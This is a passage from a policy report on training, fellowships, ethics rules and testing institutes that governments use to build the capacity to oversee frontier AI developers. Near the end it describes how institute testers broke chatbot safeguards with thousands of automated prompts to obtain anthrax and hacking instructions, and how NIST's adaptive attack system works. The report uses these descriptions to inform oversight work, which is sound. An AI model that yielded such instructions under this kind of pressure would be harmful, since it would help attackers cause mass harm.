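| Singapore: planned modules and courses | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom: courses for analysts | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| United States: GSA tracks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, in part |

Only two of the 25 items touch on oversight of developers, and neither is mainly about it. An American track contains several sessions, while a British item may be one short course, so the table is better for comparing the contents of each row than for comparing countries. Some items could also fit in other rows. Regulators need to understand data governance, for example, but the Indian ministry writes about it in connection with the government's own AI projects.

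The American course is the General Services Administration's technical track, which covers how models work, what has gone wrong with them and what developers can do about it. It requires no technical background. The track would make system cards easier for officials to read, but it was designed to make them aware of technical ideas, and judging whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion also takes practice.

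GSA's leadership and policy track, the obvious choice for a senior official, covers leading teams that use AI and making business decisions, without a technical focus. The Partnership for Public Service (2025), a non-profit, set similar priorities for its spring 2026 programme for American public-sector leaders. Its six main sessions include "Designing AI Strategy", "Fostering an AI-Ready Culture" and "Establishing AI Governance". Despite the governance session, the programme's stated aim is to prepare leaders to bring AI into their own organisations, which is different from overseeing frontier AI.

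Britain's course for senior civil servants teaches how AI can be "an agent for change" in their areas of work. Singapore's compulsory modules cover cybersecurity, data protection and AI literacy, and its optional courses cover product thinking, data governance and applications of AI. Singapore also offers leadership training. These subjects are sensible for people who run public services, but they don't prepare officials to decide whether a developer has tested a model properly.

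India's framework comes closest to addressing the oversight of frontier AI. Its introduction lists regulating the development and use of AI as one of two areas in which the public sector matters most, alongside developing policy. But the ministry built the framework around the stages of a government AI project. Officials first decide whether AI suits a problem, then build or buy a system, and finally monitor how well it works. This process does not cover a frontier model that no ministry has bought, even if the model is dangerous.

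The competency that relates to oversight is called "Understanding AI Policy Architecture". It includes knowing the rules on developing and deploying AI, finding gaps in them and anticipating unintended consequences. The ministry asks for only a "basic understanding" of existing policies from Level 1 officials, who include the secretary at the head of a ministry. It expects "expertise in policy development and analysis" from Level 3 officials, who are under secretaries, section officers and project staff.

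A secretary who knows only the basics can't easily tell whether a developer has answered a difficult question or avoided it, though it makes sense for junior officials to know the detail. A section officer may notice the evasion but lack the standing to pursue it. An exercise in which both read the same safety claim and compare their doubts would help more than separate courses for each level.

The material on buying AI would need the least adaptation. The ministry wants officials to record what data a vendor used for training and testing, how it measured performance and where the system may be biased. Mid-level officials should be able to evaluate a vendor's technical proposal. An overseer asks many of the same questions, but cannot withhold a contract if the company refuses to answer. The course would therefore have to teach officials what to do when evidence is missing, including which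 legal powers apply and whether a testing institute could run its own evaluation.

None of this requires secret material. A trainer could give a class the misuse chapters of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon and ask which tests people outside Google had repeated, what would have counted as a bad result, and how much more effort an attacker might make than the testers did. The class would need someone who could tell participants when their objections were mistaken.

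### The deeper courses and how few officials take them

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have developed a course much closer to this need. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, created it with one colleague. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he says that demand was high and that the course had reached over 400 civil servants. It aims to give them a basic understanding of what frontier AI can do. The institute gets early access to some models, so its staff can teach from tests they have run themselves. Wallich argues that governments need people who can interpret how AI systems behave and work across technical and policy fields.

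A course created by two people is cheap but hard to sustain. Frontier AI changes so quickly that someone has to rewrite the examples every few months, and the staff best able to do so are also the ones the institute needs for testing. Wallich now works for the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit.

The AI Accelerator trains data analysts to become data scientists, and data scientists to become machine learning engineers, who build and run AI systems. The Government Digital Service's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) reports 49 graduates in the first year. The second cohort drawn from several departments had 25 participants from 17 public bodies. Their final projects covered chatbots, large language models, machine learning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

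Engineers learn some useful lessons for oversight by building a chatbot. An engineer who has seen a system's accuracy fall because users phrased their questions differently will understand why a developer's test score depends on how the test was run. But the Accelerator prepares people to build tools for departments, not to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Both courses reach a tiny share of the service. The table uses rounded staff numbers and includes GSA's 2024 series for comparison, although much of that series was introductory.

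| Course | Officials reached | Approximate size of service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute training | Over 400 | 550,000 | 0.07% |
| UK AI Accelerator, first year | 49 | 550,000 | 0.009% |
| GSA training series, 2024 | Over 14,000 registered | 2.3 million | 0.6% at most |

The institute's course has reached about one British civil servant in 1,400, and the Accelerator about one in 11,000. The American share is a maximum because some people who registered may not have attended, and some may have worked for state or local governments. It also includes people on the buying and leadership tracks, so the share who studied the technical material is probably much smaller.

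A similar calculation isn't possible from the headline figures for India and Singapore, because neither country's figures show how many people took a deeper course. Singapore's new academy opens its deeper courses to all officers, and the ministry's outline sets no target for how many should take them.

A share of 0.07% may be adequate, because most civil servants will never deal with a frontier developer. A benefits adviser or prison officer doesn't need to interpret a model evaluation. If 400 posts in the British government involve such work, 400 trained officials could be enough, provided they hold those posts. The total doesn't show how many advise ministers or how many have since moved to other jobs.

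Rotation makes a one-off course much less valuable. Suppose a government has 400 posts that need trained officials, and everyone who leaves one moves to unrelated work. With two-year postings, it must train 200 newcomers a year to keep every post covered. It must train 300 a year with the 16-month postings that Iyer and Mani found in India, but only 80 with five-year postings. With longer postings, the same trainers would have fewer people to teach and could teach each of them for longer.

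The Accelerator's cross-government programme had more demand than places, so the Government Digital Service now lets departments pay for their own cohorts. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency was the first to do so. But departments mostly pay for skills they can use themselves. Overseeing frontier AI benefits the whole government, so no single department has much reason to buy training in it, and central government would probably have to fund it.

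### Consultants and developers as teachers

Britain will depend on outside firms for some time after opening its own school. *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office extended its arrangements with the consultancies KPMG and EY to the end of March 2028. KPMG's contract is worth up to £319.2 million and EY's up to £136.8 million. The contracts cover training in many subjects, including AI, so only part of the £456 million is for AI training.

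Ministers want to do more of the teaching in-house. Government Skills' *About us* lists less duplication and lower spending on outside providers among the aims of the new school. The Cabinet Office awarded the latest contracts without a competition, arguing that a change of supplier would disrupt the move to the new school. It also says these contracts are much smaller than the roughly £2 billion of contracts the previous government had planned. A temporary extension is reasonable if the alternative is a gap in training, but it gives the two firms 17 months of work after the school's launch. The school will need its own teachers when the extension ends.

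Consultancies can organise courses for hundreds of thousands of people, which a testing institute can't. They also sell advice on adopting AI and have alliances with large technology companies such as Microsoft, so they have a commercial interest in government using more AI. That interest matters little in a lesson on protecting personal data, but it would matter more in one on whether the government should restrict a model.

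Technology companies also teach civil servants directly. In October 2025 the Government Digital Service launched Get Tech Certified, an annual campaign in which civil servants earn industry certificates in subjects such as cloud computing and cybersecurity. The service works with technology providers on the campaign and hopes it will reduce reliance on contractors. It may well do so, but staff who hold a certificate in one company's products have a reason to keep choosing them, so the government may come to depend more on those providers.

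India has gone further by involving a frontier developer in its training. On 21 October 2026, Karmayogi Bharat, the state-owned company that runs iGOT, announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The agreement will add material from OpenAI Academy, the developer's training programme, to the platform for central and state employees. According to Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026), the partners want officials to use AI confidently and responsibly and to improve public services. An OpenAI representative spoke of building practical skills among the platform's 17 million users.

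A strong reason to let AI developers teach officials is that their knowledge is current. A developer knows what its next model can do before any government trainer does, and can revise its lessons when it releases the model. It also sees how millions of people misuse or misunderstand its product. By contrast, the Indian ministry's framework, published in March 2025, tells officials that AI applications can perform only "a narrow set of tasks", which was badly out of date by late 2026.

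The developer's material is also cheap. OpenAI already offers much of its Academy material to the public for free, and adding a learner to an online platform costs very little. A government that wrote the same lessons itself would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more, or take engineers away from other work. The developer's material seems good value for teaching a clerk to check a chatbot's summary against the original document.

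Dependence on a vendor is the more familiar risk. The ministry's list of recommended courses already included one on building applications with Watson, IBM's AI brand, though IBM had moved its newer AI products to the name watsonx in 2023, two years before the ministry published the list. Officials who learn one product may have to start again if the company renames it, raises its price or withdraws it. The Capacity Building Commission argued in February 2026 that open-source tools would prevent lock-in and leave public officials, not vendors, in control of government systems. Eight months later, iGOT's operator signed the agreement with OpenAI. The agreement may make OpenAI's products the ones officials know best, though it doesn't stop India from using open-source tools.

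A developer can also shape how officials see its products without saying anything false. A course might teach that clear instructions reduce errors, which is true and useful, but an official who hears this often may come to blame users for errors. A lesson on safety might describe the developer's tests accurately but omit the risks it doesn't test for. Years later, the same official may have to decide whether the company handled an incident properly, knowing no standard except the company's own account of good practice.

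Companies have been teaching the people who judge their products for longer in medicine. In 2010 Spurling and colleagues reviewed research on the information that drug companies give doctors. Most studies either found no clear effect or linked the information to more frequent, more expensive or worse prescribing. The reviewers found no evidence that it improved prescribing overall. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors choose between competing drugs and most iGOT users won't be choosing between products. But the findings suggest that a teacher's commercial interests can influence professionals even when they know about those interests.

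Inviting several developers to teach would make officials less likely to favour one company, but it would do less to counter interests that all developers share, such as avoiding compulsory tests or keeping incident reports confidential. A course on oversight needs teachers without those interests, such as staff of a testing institute or university researchers without industry funding. Recruiting them can be hard. Wallich points out that security clearance in Britain is slow and restrictive, and can stop experts who haven't lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

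Developers can still contribute to a course on oversight as witnesses for officials to question. An engineer from OpenAI could present a safety claim to a class and answer questions about it. Once the engineer had left, someone from a testing institute could go through which answers were convincing. Officials would learn what the developer currently knows and practise assessing its claims, which a course on writing good prompts leaves out. India could do this without ending its agreement with OpenAI, by keeping the company's Academy material for lessons on using AI and giving independent experts control of any course on regulating it.

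## Fellowships and secondments

Fellowships and secondments can give officials months or years with experts, rather than the few hours or weeks a course provides. Experts can join government for a fixed term, and officials can spend time with university researchers or go on secondment to a company or testing institute.

In each case, knowledge has to reach the generalists who stay. A visiting expert teaches mostly by working beside them. She reads the same system card and explains why she distrusts a figure, and after a few months her colleagues learn to question similar figures themselves. An official who has spent time with researchers returns with better questions and a list of people to call. An official back from a company knows how its staff decide that a model is ready for release, and therefore which documents to ask for. This fails if the expert sits in a separate team or the returning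 official moves straight to an unrelated job, such as one in transport.

### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the American government's central personnel office, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. OPM sought 1,000 people for the first cohort, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports that the federal government lost over 300,000 employees that year, and Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the administration pushed out more than 20,000 technologists.

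OPM advertises the posts and assesses applicants. An agency then has to hire them, pay them and give them a project. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and law, explains in *US Tech Force* that agencies can hire through a legal route called Schedule A. This route avoids the formal rating and ranking of applicants, which is one reason ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days.

Technology companies play a large part in the programme. OPM named 29 partners at the launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and later added nine more. Partners offer training material, nominate employees for temporary service and help recruits find jobs in industry afterwards. OPM also plans to bring in more than 100 experienced managers from these companies to lead the younger recruits. Of the six companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September 2026, only Anthropic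 is on neither list of partners.

Recruitment has been slow. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, half the goal of 1,000. At the pace since June, about 88 new starters a month, the total would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, when the earliest recruits will be halfway through a two-year term.

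The delay doesn't seem to come from a lack of applicants. In June, OPM's director told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were ready to hire, though this total includes other programmes (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* reports that the Energy Department's chief information officer told a conference that if Tech Force brought her 300 people, her personnel office might take a month to get them started. In a LinkedIn post, another official blamed the legal preference for veterans, and was put on administrative leave for a time as a result.

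LawAI had warned of something similar. An older programme, the Presidential Management Fellows, also let OPM choose finalists and left hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the government closed it in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably discouraged some agencies from hiring them.

### Software builders and overseers

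Kupor's figure of 500 doesn't separate recruits by the kind of work they do. OPM's descriptions of the programme list projects in AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital service delivery, but not in evaluating frontier models. LawAI thinks such evaluations would fit the programme well and might attract good applicants, because they can rarely get experience of national security work elsewhere.

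The military branch of the programme, War Force, has a similar purpose. *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes a plan to recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, machine learning, automation and data systems. None of the roughly 500 Tech Force placements is documented as being for overseeing frontier developers. The true number may be higher, since the Commerce Department takes part and its testing institute could use such recruits.

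Earlier American programmes also concentrated on the government's own technology. The AI talent surge, which President Biden ordered in October 2023, brought in about 250 people within a year. Some worked on policy, but the total doesn't show how many. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers, and its largest class yet finished in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which dates from 2012, places more experienced technologists in agencies and recruited a group of AI specialists for the talent surge.

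| Programme | People | Usual term | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | About 500 by November 2026 | Two years | Modernising systems and adopting AI |
| AI talent surge, 2023–24 | About 250 | Varied | Using AI in government, with some policy work |
| US Digital Corps, 2024 cohort | 70 | Two years | Building digital services |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Usually fewer than 50 a year | One year, renewable | Improving public services and systems |

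Tech Force is the largest of these programmes, but its structure makes it hard for permanent staff to learn from it. Its teams report directly to the head of the agency or a delegate, and LawAI warns that they could become insular. The young recruits will learn from managers on leave from industry, but the agency's generalists may never meet either group. An agency could partly fix this by assigning a permanent official to each project and asking that official to present the results.

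Keeping some of the fellows would also help. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a US House bill from Representative James Walkinshaw that would make it easier for fellows to stay. LawAI suggests that the president could do much the same by executive order, giving former fellows three years in which to apply for permanent posts without competing against the public.

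### Fellows on private money

In the United States, private donors often fund AI policy fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service teaches experts about policy, then funds them for one or two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. TechCongress, an older non-profit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Congressional offices are small, so a fellow who can read a model evaluation may write the questions a senator asks a developer.

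The dispute is over who funds the fellowships. Horizon received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in Grantable's grants database. Horizon also gives grants, including $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, first backed Horizon and was also an early backer of OpenAI.

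Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replies that it pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

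There is a similar argument about staff on loan from universities and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows these institutions to keep paying experts while they work for the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House this way from a Georgetown University research centre. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to several agencies that large AI companies were using these staffing arrangements to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

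Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show who paid whom but not that money changed a decision, and many people with no link to Anthropic wanted the chip restrictions. Donors often fund people who already agree with them, but this can still distort advice. If one donor pays for a large share of the AI experts in Congress, lawmakers will hear that donor's school of thought more often, even if every fellow is honest.

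More funders with different views would reduce the problem. The free-market R Street Institute, for example, runs a six-week course for congressional staff and says in its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* that it takes a "market-oriented" view. Public money would be a cleaner solution and fairly cheap, since fifty fellows at $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year.

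In 2025 the British government announced an Open-Source AI Fellowship, for which the AI developer Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The fellows build tools for government, so they have no direct say over Meta's models, but the departments they help may come to see Meta as a partner.

### Officials who spend time with researchers

Imperial College London runs an AI Policy Fellowship for serving officials. The Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes the 2025 cohort of 20 senior British civil servants. Over nine months they attended four in-person sessions, and each worked on a project with an Imperial academic as mentor. They kept their government jobs throughout, so they could apply what they learned directly to their departments' work.

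At the last session, fellows presented projects on trade in AI for health, explainable AI for safety-critical uses, language models that summarise evidence, the effect of AI on civil service jobs, and Britain's overall AI capability. Most were about using AI or building up the industry, and none was about whether a frontier developer had tested a model properly.

Some of the teaching would still help with that question. Government evaluators told the fellows to record how long a task takes before they introduce an AI tool, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tool made a difference. They also advised asking staff how much time they spent on a task rather than how much they saved, since people estimate savings badly. Asking for a baseline is just as useful when assessing a developer's claims, such as Google's claims about the pace of its AI research. Imperial could bring the fellowship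 closer to oversight by giving a few fellows a system card as their project and a mentor who tests models.

American officers have similar opportunities, which also mostly involve using AI. One of the *2026 AI Policy Fellows* at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, is a Marine Corps pilot who earlier held a fellowship that the US Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During that earlier fellowship, the pilot built AI agents to speed up writing military requirements.

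The nearest Indian schemes are general. Officers of the Indian Administrative Service can take study leave or government-funded places at universities, and the Department of Science and Technology funds researchers who want to work on science policy. An officer could spend a year at an Indian Institute of Technology studying model evaluation, but she would have to do so on her own initiative. To bring in people from outside government, India relies on lateral entry and on contracts, such as those that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, offers to young professionals.

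Singapore's Smart Nation Fellowship brings experienced technologists into government for short periods, mainly to work on digital services. The Public Service Division also temporarily places promising officers in private companies. Neither Singapore nor India has a well-known fellowship for overseeing frontier AI developers, though ministries may arrange individual postings without announcing them.

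### Postings to companies and testing institutes

More American officials may soon go on secondment to companies. In June 2026 Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force, told the conference that OPM wanted federal staff to work in industry for a while and then return. The Defense Department already has an exchange programme for cyber and information technology staff, and bills in both houses of Congress would create one for NASA. Hennecken said NASA staff had previously spent only a week or two at companies, which was too short to understand them properly.

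An official who spent a year inside a frontier developer would learn things that no system card contains. These might include who can delay a release, which tests the company runs but leaves out of its reports, and how much time safety staff get before a launch. But the company would decide which meetings she attended, and would probably make her promise to keep its secrets. If she later had to investigate the company, she might know which document to ask for but be unable to say how she knew. She would also have friends there, and perhaps a job offer.

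A posting to a testing institute avoids most of these problems. The official would see models from several companies, and nobody there would profit from a favourable result. She could see firsthand how a tester gets a much higher score by changing a model's instructions. In Britain the institute and the AI policy teams belong to the same department, so managers could arrange such postings without a new law. The institute's staff would have to supervise someone who can't yet run a test alone. That effort is justified only if the official then spends a couple of years in a job that uses what she learned.

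### Stock, recusal and cooling-off periods

Someone on loan from a company may have to judge their own employer. According to the Office of Government Ethics, American law requires officials to recuse themselves from matters in which they have a financial interest. A separate rule prohibits anyone but the government from paying them for government work.

The pay rule nearly blocked part of Tech Force. Technology companies give staff shares that vest (become theirs) in instalments while they stay employed. OPM argues that asking recruits to give these up would be unworkable. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that employees on unpaid leave could generally keep their shares, because the company had awarded them for earlier work.

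The opinion gives the example of an employee who receives an award in December 2024 that vests quarterly over three years, and who spends 2026 working in government. A third of the award would vest during that year and another third after the employee returned to the company. The employee would therefore have a stake in the company's share price while working for the government.

OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their company. It also described them as working on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions". An engineer repairing a payment system at the Treasury could realistically meet both conditions. An OpenAI engineer advising on frontier AI would find them very hard to meet, because any rule for frontier models affects OpenAI. Recusal would keep her out of most of the work the government needed her for.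 The arrangement may therefore supply people to build software, but it is poorly suited to oversight.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is safe even for builders. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov/FCW that letting someone with AI stock advise on AI "would have been a no-go" at the time. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to an employer.

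The Defense Department's exchange has stricter rules, which the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) sets out. People from companies must disclose their finances and may not see non-public information that has business value. They may not supervise the department's employees unless the secretary asks for it. Tech Force, by contrast, recruits managers from companies to lead teams.

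Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave government. American officials above a certain salary may not contact their old agency on official business for a year after leaving. Most Tech Force recruits earn too little for this rule to apply, though they can never represent a company in a specific matter they handled in government. In Britain, senior officials may have to wait up to two years before taking some jobs, and in India they need permission for commercial work in the first year after retirement.

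Salary thresholds are easy to avoid. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, analysed the pay of 22 million American federal employees and found that unusually many earned just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies respond to the incentive, accepting $6,400 less in pay to stay below the threshold. The effect appeared at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, only after the rule began to apply there. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who had fewer outside options under the rule, then brought more enforcement actions.

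Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model to estimate what other rules would do, compared with the present one-year restriction.

| Change | Leniency towards companies | People willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the restriction | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

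These results come from a model of the whole federal workforce, not from an experiment. They suggest that checking officials' decisions has a far larger effect than delaying their next job, but also deters more applicants. A large agency might be able to tolerate losing 4% of applicants, but in a testing team of thirty, that could mean losing the only person who understands biological risk.

### What studies of other regulators found

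Researchers have two main explanations of how the hope of a job in industry affects officials. In the "quid pro quo" account, officials go easy on companies that might hire them, which is one way regulatory capture can happen. In the "schooling" account, officials gain by mastering complicated rules and enforcing them, because companies will pay for that knowledge.

The clearest evidence of favours to future employers comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms they later joined. Their grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postcode area, perhaps because they hoped to work there. The effect was stronger in years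 when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that examiners had approved weaker applications.

Banking looks different in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), which draws on about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. More of them left for banks when enforcement was strict, which fits the schooling account. If officials won jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at such times. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the better educated left sooner.

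In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired a former regulator. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility was about 7.5% lower than average. Debt also fell, so the firms seem to have wanted someone who could make them safer. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire.

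The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see each examiner's decisions. The banking studies relied on public enforcement actions and counts of job moves, which would miss a quiet favour to one bank. Both kinds of study could be right if an official was strict with banks in general but lenient with the one she hoped to join. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out, and Shive and Forster conclude only that any trading of favours isn't flagrant.

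The jobs also differ. A patent examiner decides mostly alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval as largely a rubber stamp. Severe action against a bank is public, and one person can't easily drop it unnoticed. Employers may also hire for different reasons, since a bank in trouble with its regulator needs someone who knows the rules.

Even studies of the whole American government have conflicting results. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that a typical agency with strong revolving-door incentives imposed 8.9 fewer rules. But Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that officials who move to industry issue more enforcement actions than those who don't. This may be because talented officials get both the most demanding regulatory work and the best offers from companies, in which case their stricter record wouldn't be evidence that the prospect of a job made them strict.

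People who come from industry may bring a bias with them. Toynbee and two colleagues studied SEC staff who check companies' accounts. Toynbee explains in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that staff who had worked for an accounting firm were less likely to find an error in accounts that firm had audited, even though they had no money at stake. The bias faded as they gained experience. But it could last several years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Conflicted Regulators* (2024), while the SEC restricts such reviews only in the first year. An expert who joins for two years may therefore leave before the bias has faded.

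Holding both jobs at once seems risky too. Heese (2022, *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?*) studied a German accounting regulator that let its senior staff sit on company boards. Companies were less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one of these staff members, even though their risk of accounting manipulation was more often above normal. A Tech Force manager on leave is in a somewhat similar position but has less power over the company.

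Oversight of frontier AI probably resembles patent examination more than bank supervision. A few people make judgements that outsiders can't easily check, and they know which few companies might hire them. But there are far fewer cases than at the patent office. With only a few dozen important models a year, nobody could detect a 15% bias statistically. Governments would have to review individual judgements instead, for example by having a second evaluator with no ties to the company read the same test results before seeing the first evaluator's conclusion.

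### Expert reserves for an emergency

Fellowships are too slow for a crisis. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes emergencies in which the American government would need outside specialists within days or weeks, such as someone using a frontier model for a major cyberattack or triggering a backdoor in critical infrastructure. Even the government's faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year, and many of the experts aren't American citizens.

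The existing routes also have legal gaps. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which Buchanan joined the White House, doesn't cover staff of for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Agencies can appoint people as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do.

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up when needed, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. This would cost much less than keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll, and the reservists would stay up to date by spending most of their time in their normal jobs. The training could also include the generalists who would make the decisions, so that they would know the experts before an attack. A cheaper version would keep experts on retainer.

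AI companies might not release their specialists in a crisis because, as LawAI points out, they would need the same people themselves. The people who know a model best also work for the company that made it, and that company may be to blame for the crisis. A reserve would need enough members from rival companies, universities and non-profits for officials to get advice from someone with no stake in the answer.

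## Government institutes that test AI models

A reserve of outside experts helps only if someone in government already knows whom to call and why. A testing institute can provide permanent staff who know this. Its technical staff examine frontier models, and generalists elsewhere in government rely on their findings instead of learning to run the tests themselves.

Britain spends £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute, or about £120 for each of the country's 550,000 civil servants. Spending the same money on a short course for every official wouldn't teach any of them to break a model's safeguards. Specialists working together can also check one another's results, which a lone expert in a policy team can't do. However, the official who advises the minister now judges a summary and may never see the underlying evidence.

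### From model access to a minister's desk

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its agreements with frontier developers, the centre gets access to models before and after release, exchanges test results with the company in confidence, and is exempt from the normal terms of service (NIST, 2026). It needs the exemption because an ordinary user who kept asking a chatbot for help with a weapon would break the company's rules and could lose their account.

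Companies can also refuse to give an institute access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and that a week earlier it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to embarrass one whose next model it wants to test. There is no public evidence that the British institute has held back for this reason, but officials reading its reports should know about this incentive.

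Once they have the model, testers try to make it misbehave. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A five-hour test would have found that the safeguards held, so a finding that testers failed to break a model means little unless the reader knows how long they tried.

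The American centre has built a system that measures this effort directly. It generates many attacks, keeps the ones that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. NIST built it because standard security tests often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. The result is more useful to officials, because a safeguard that takes a month to break deters more attackers than one that takes an afternoon.

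Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. One test at the British institute is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Testers record how far the model gets and how fast.

Accounts differ on how much testers know about how the models are trained. The New York Times reports that the British researchers receive no information about the training of the top models, while the AI Security Institute advertises on its website "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies share their general methods but not the details of a particular model. This matters because testers who don't know what a model was trained on can't easily tell whether it learned a skill or memorised the answers to a test.

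In many cases the company gets the results first, so that it can repair its safeguards. The American centre also chairs a taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. They contribute expertise the centre lacks and take the findings back to their own agencies. The British institute publishes some research, but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

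Ministers receive much shorter summaries of the research. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter based on research by about a hundred specialists, and his office published it the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs that day to support an international agreement on AI.

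Burnham also read out the institute's qualification that it remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace human control. But the headlines used his own phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", which sounds much more certain than the letter.

### Four places to put specialists

The British institute began in November 2023 and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department. The institute then moved to the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Its official page now places it in the Cabinet Office, although its own website still names the old department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes a year, or about three generations of frontier models. The move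 put the institute nearer the top of government but further from the departments that would write and enforce most rules.

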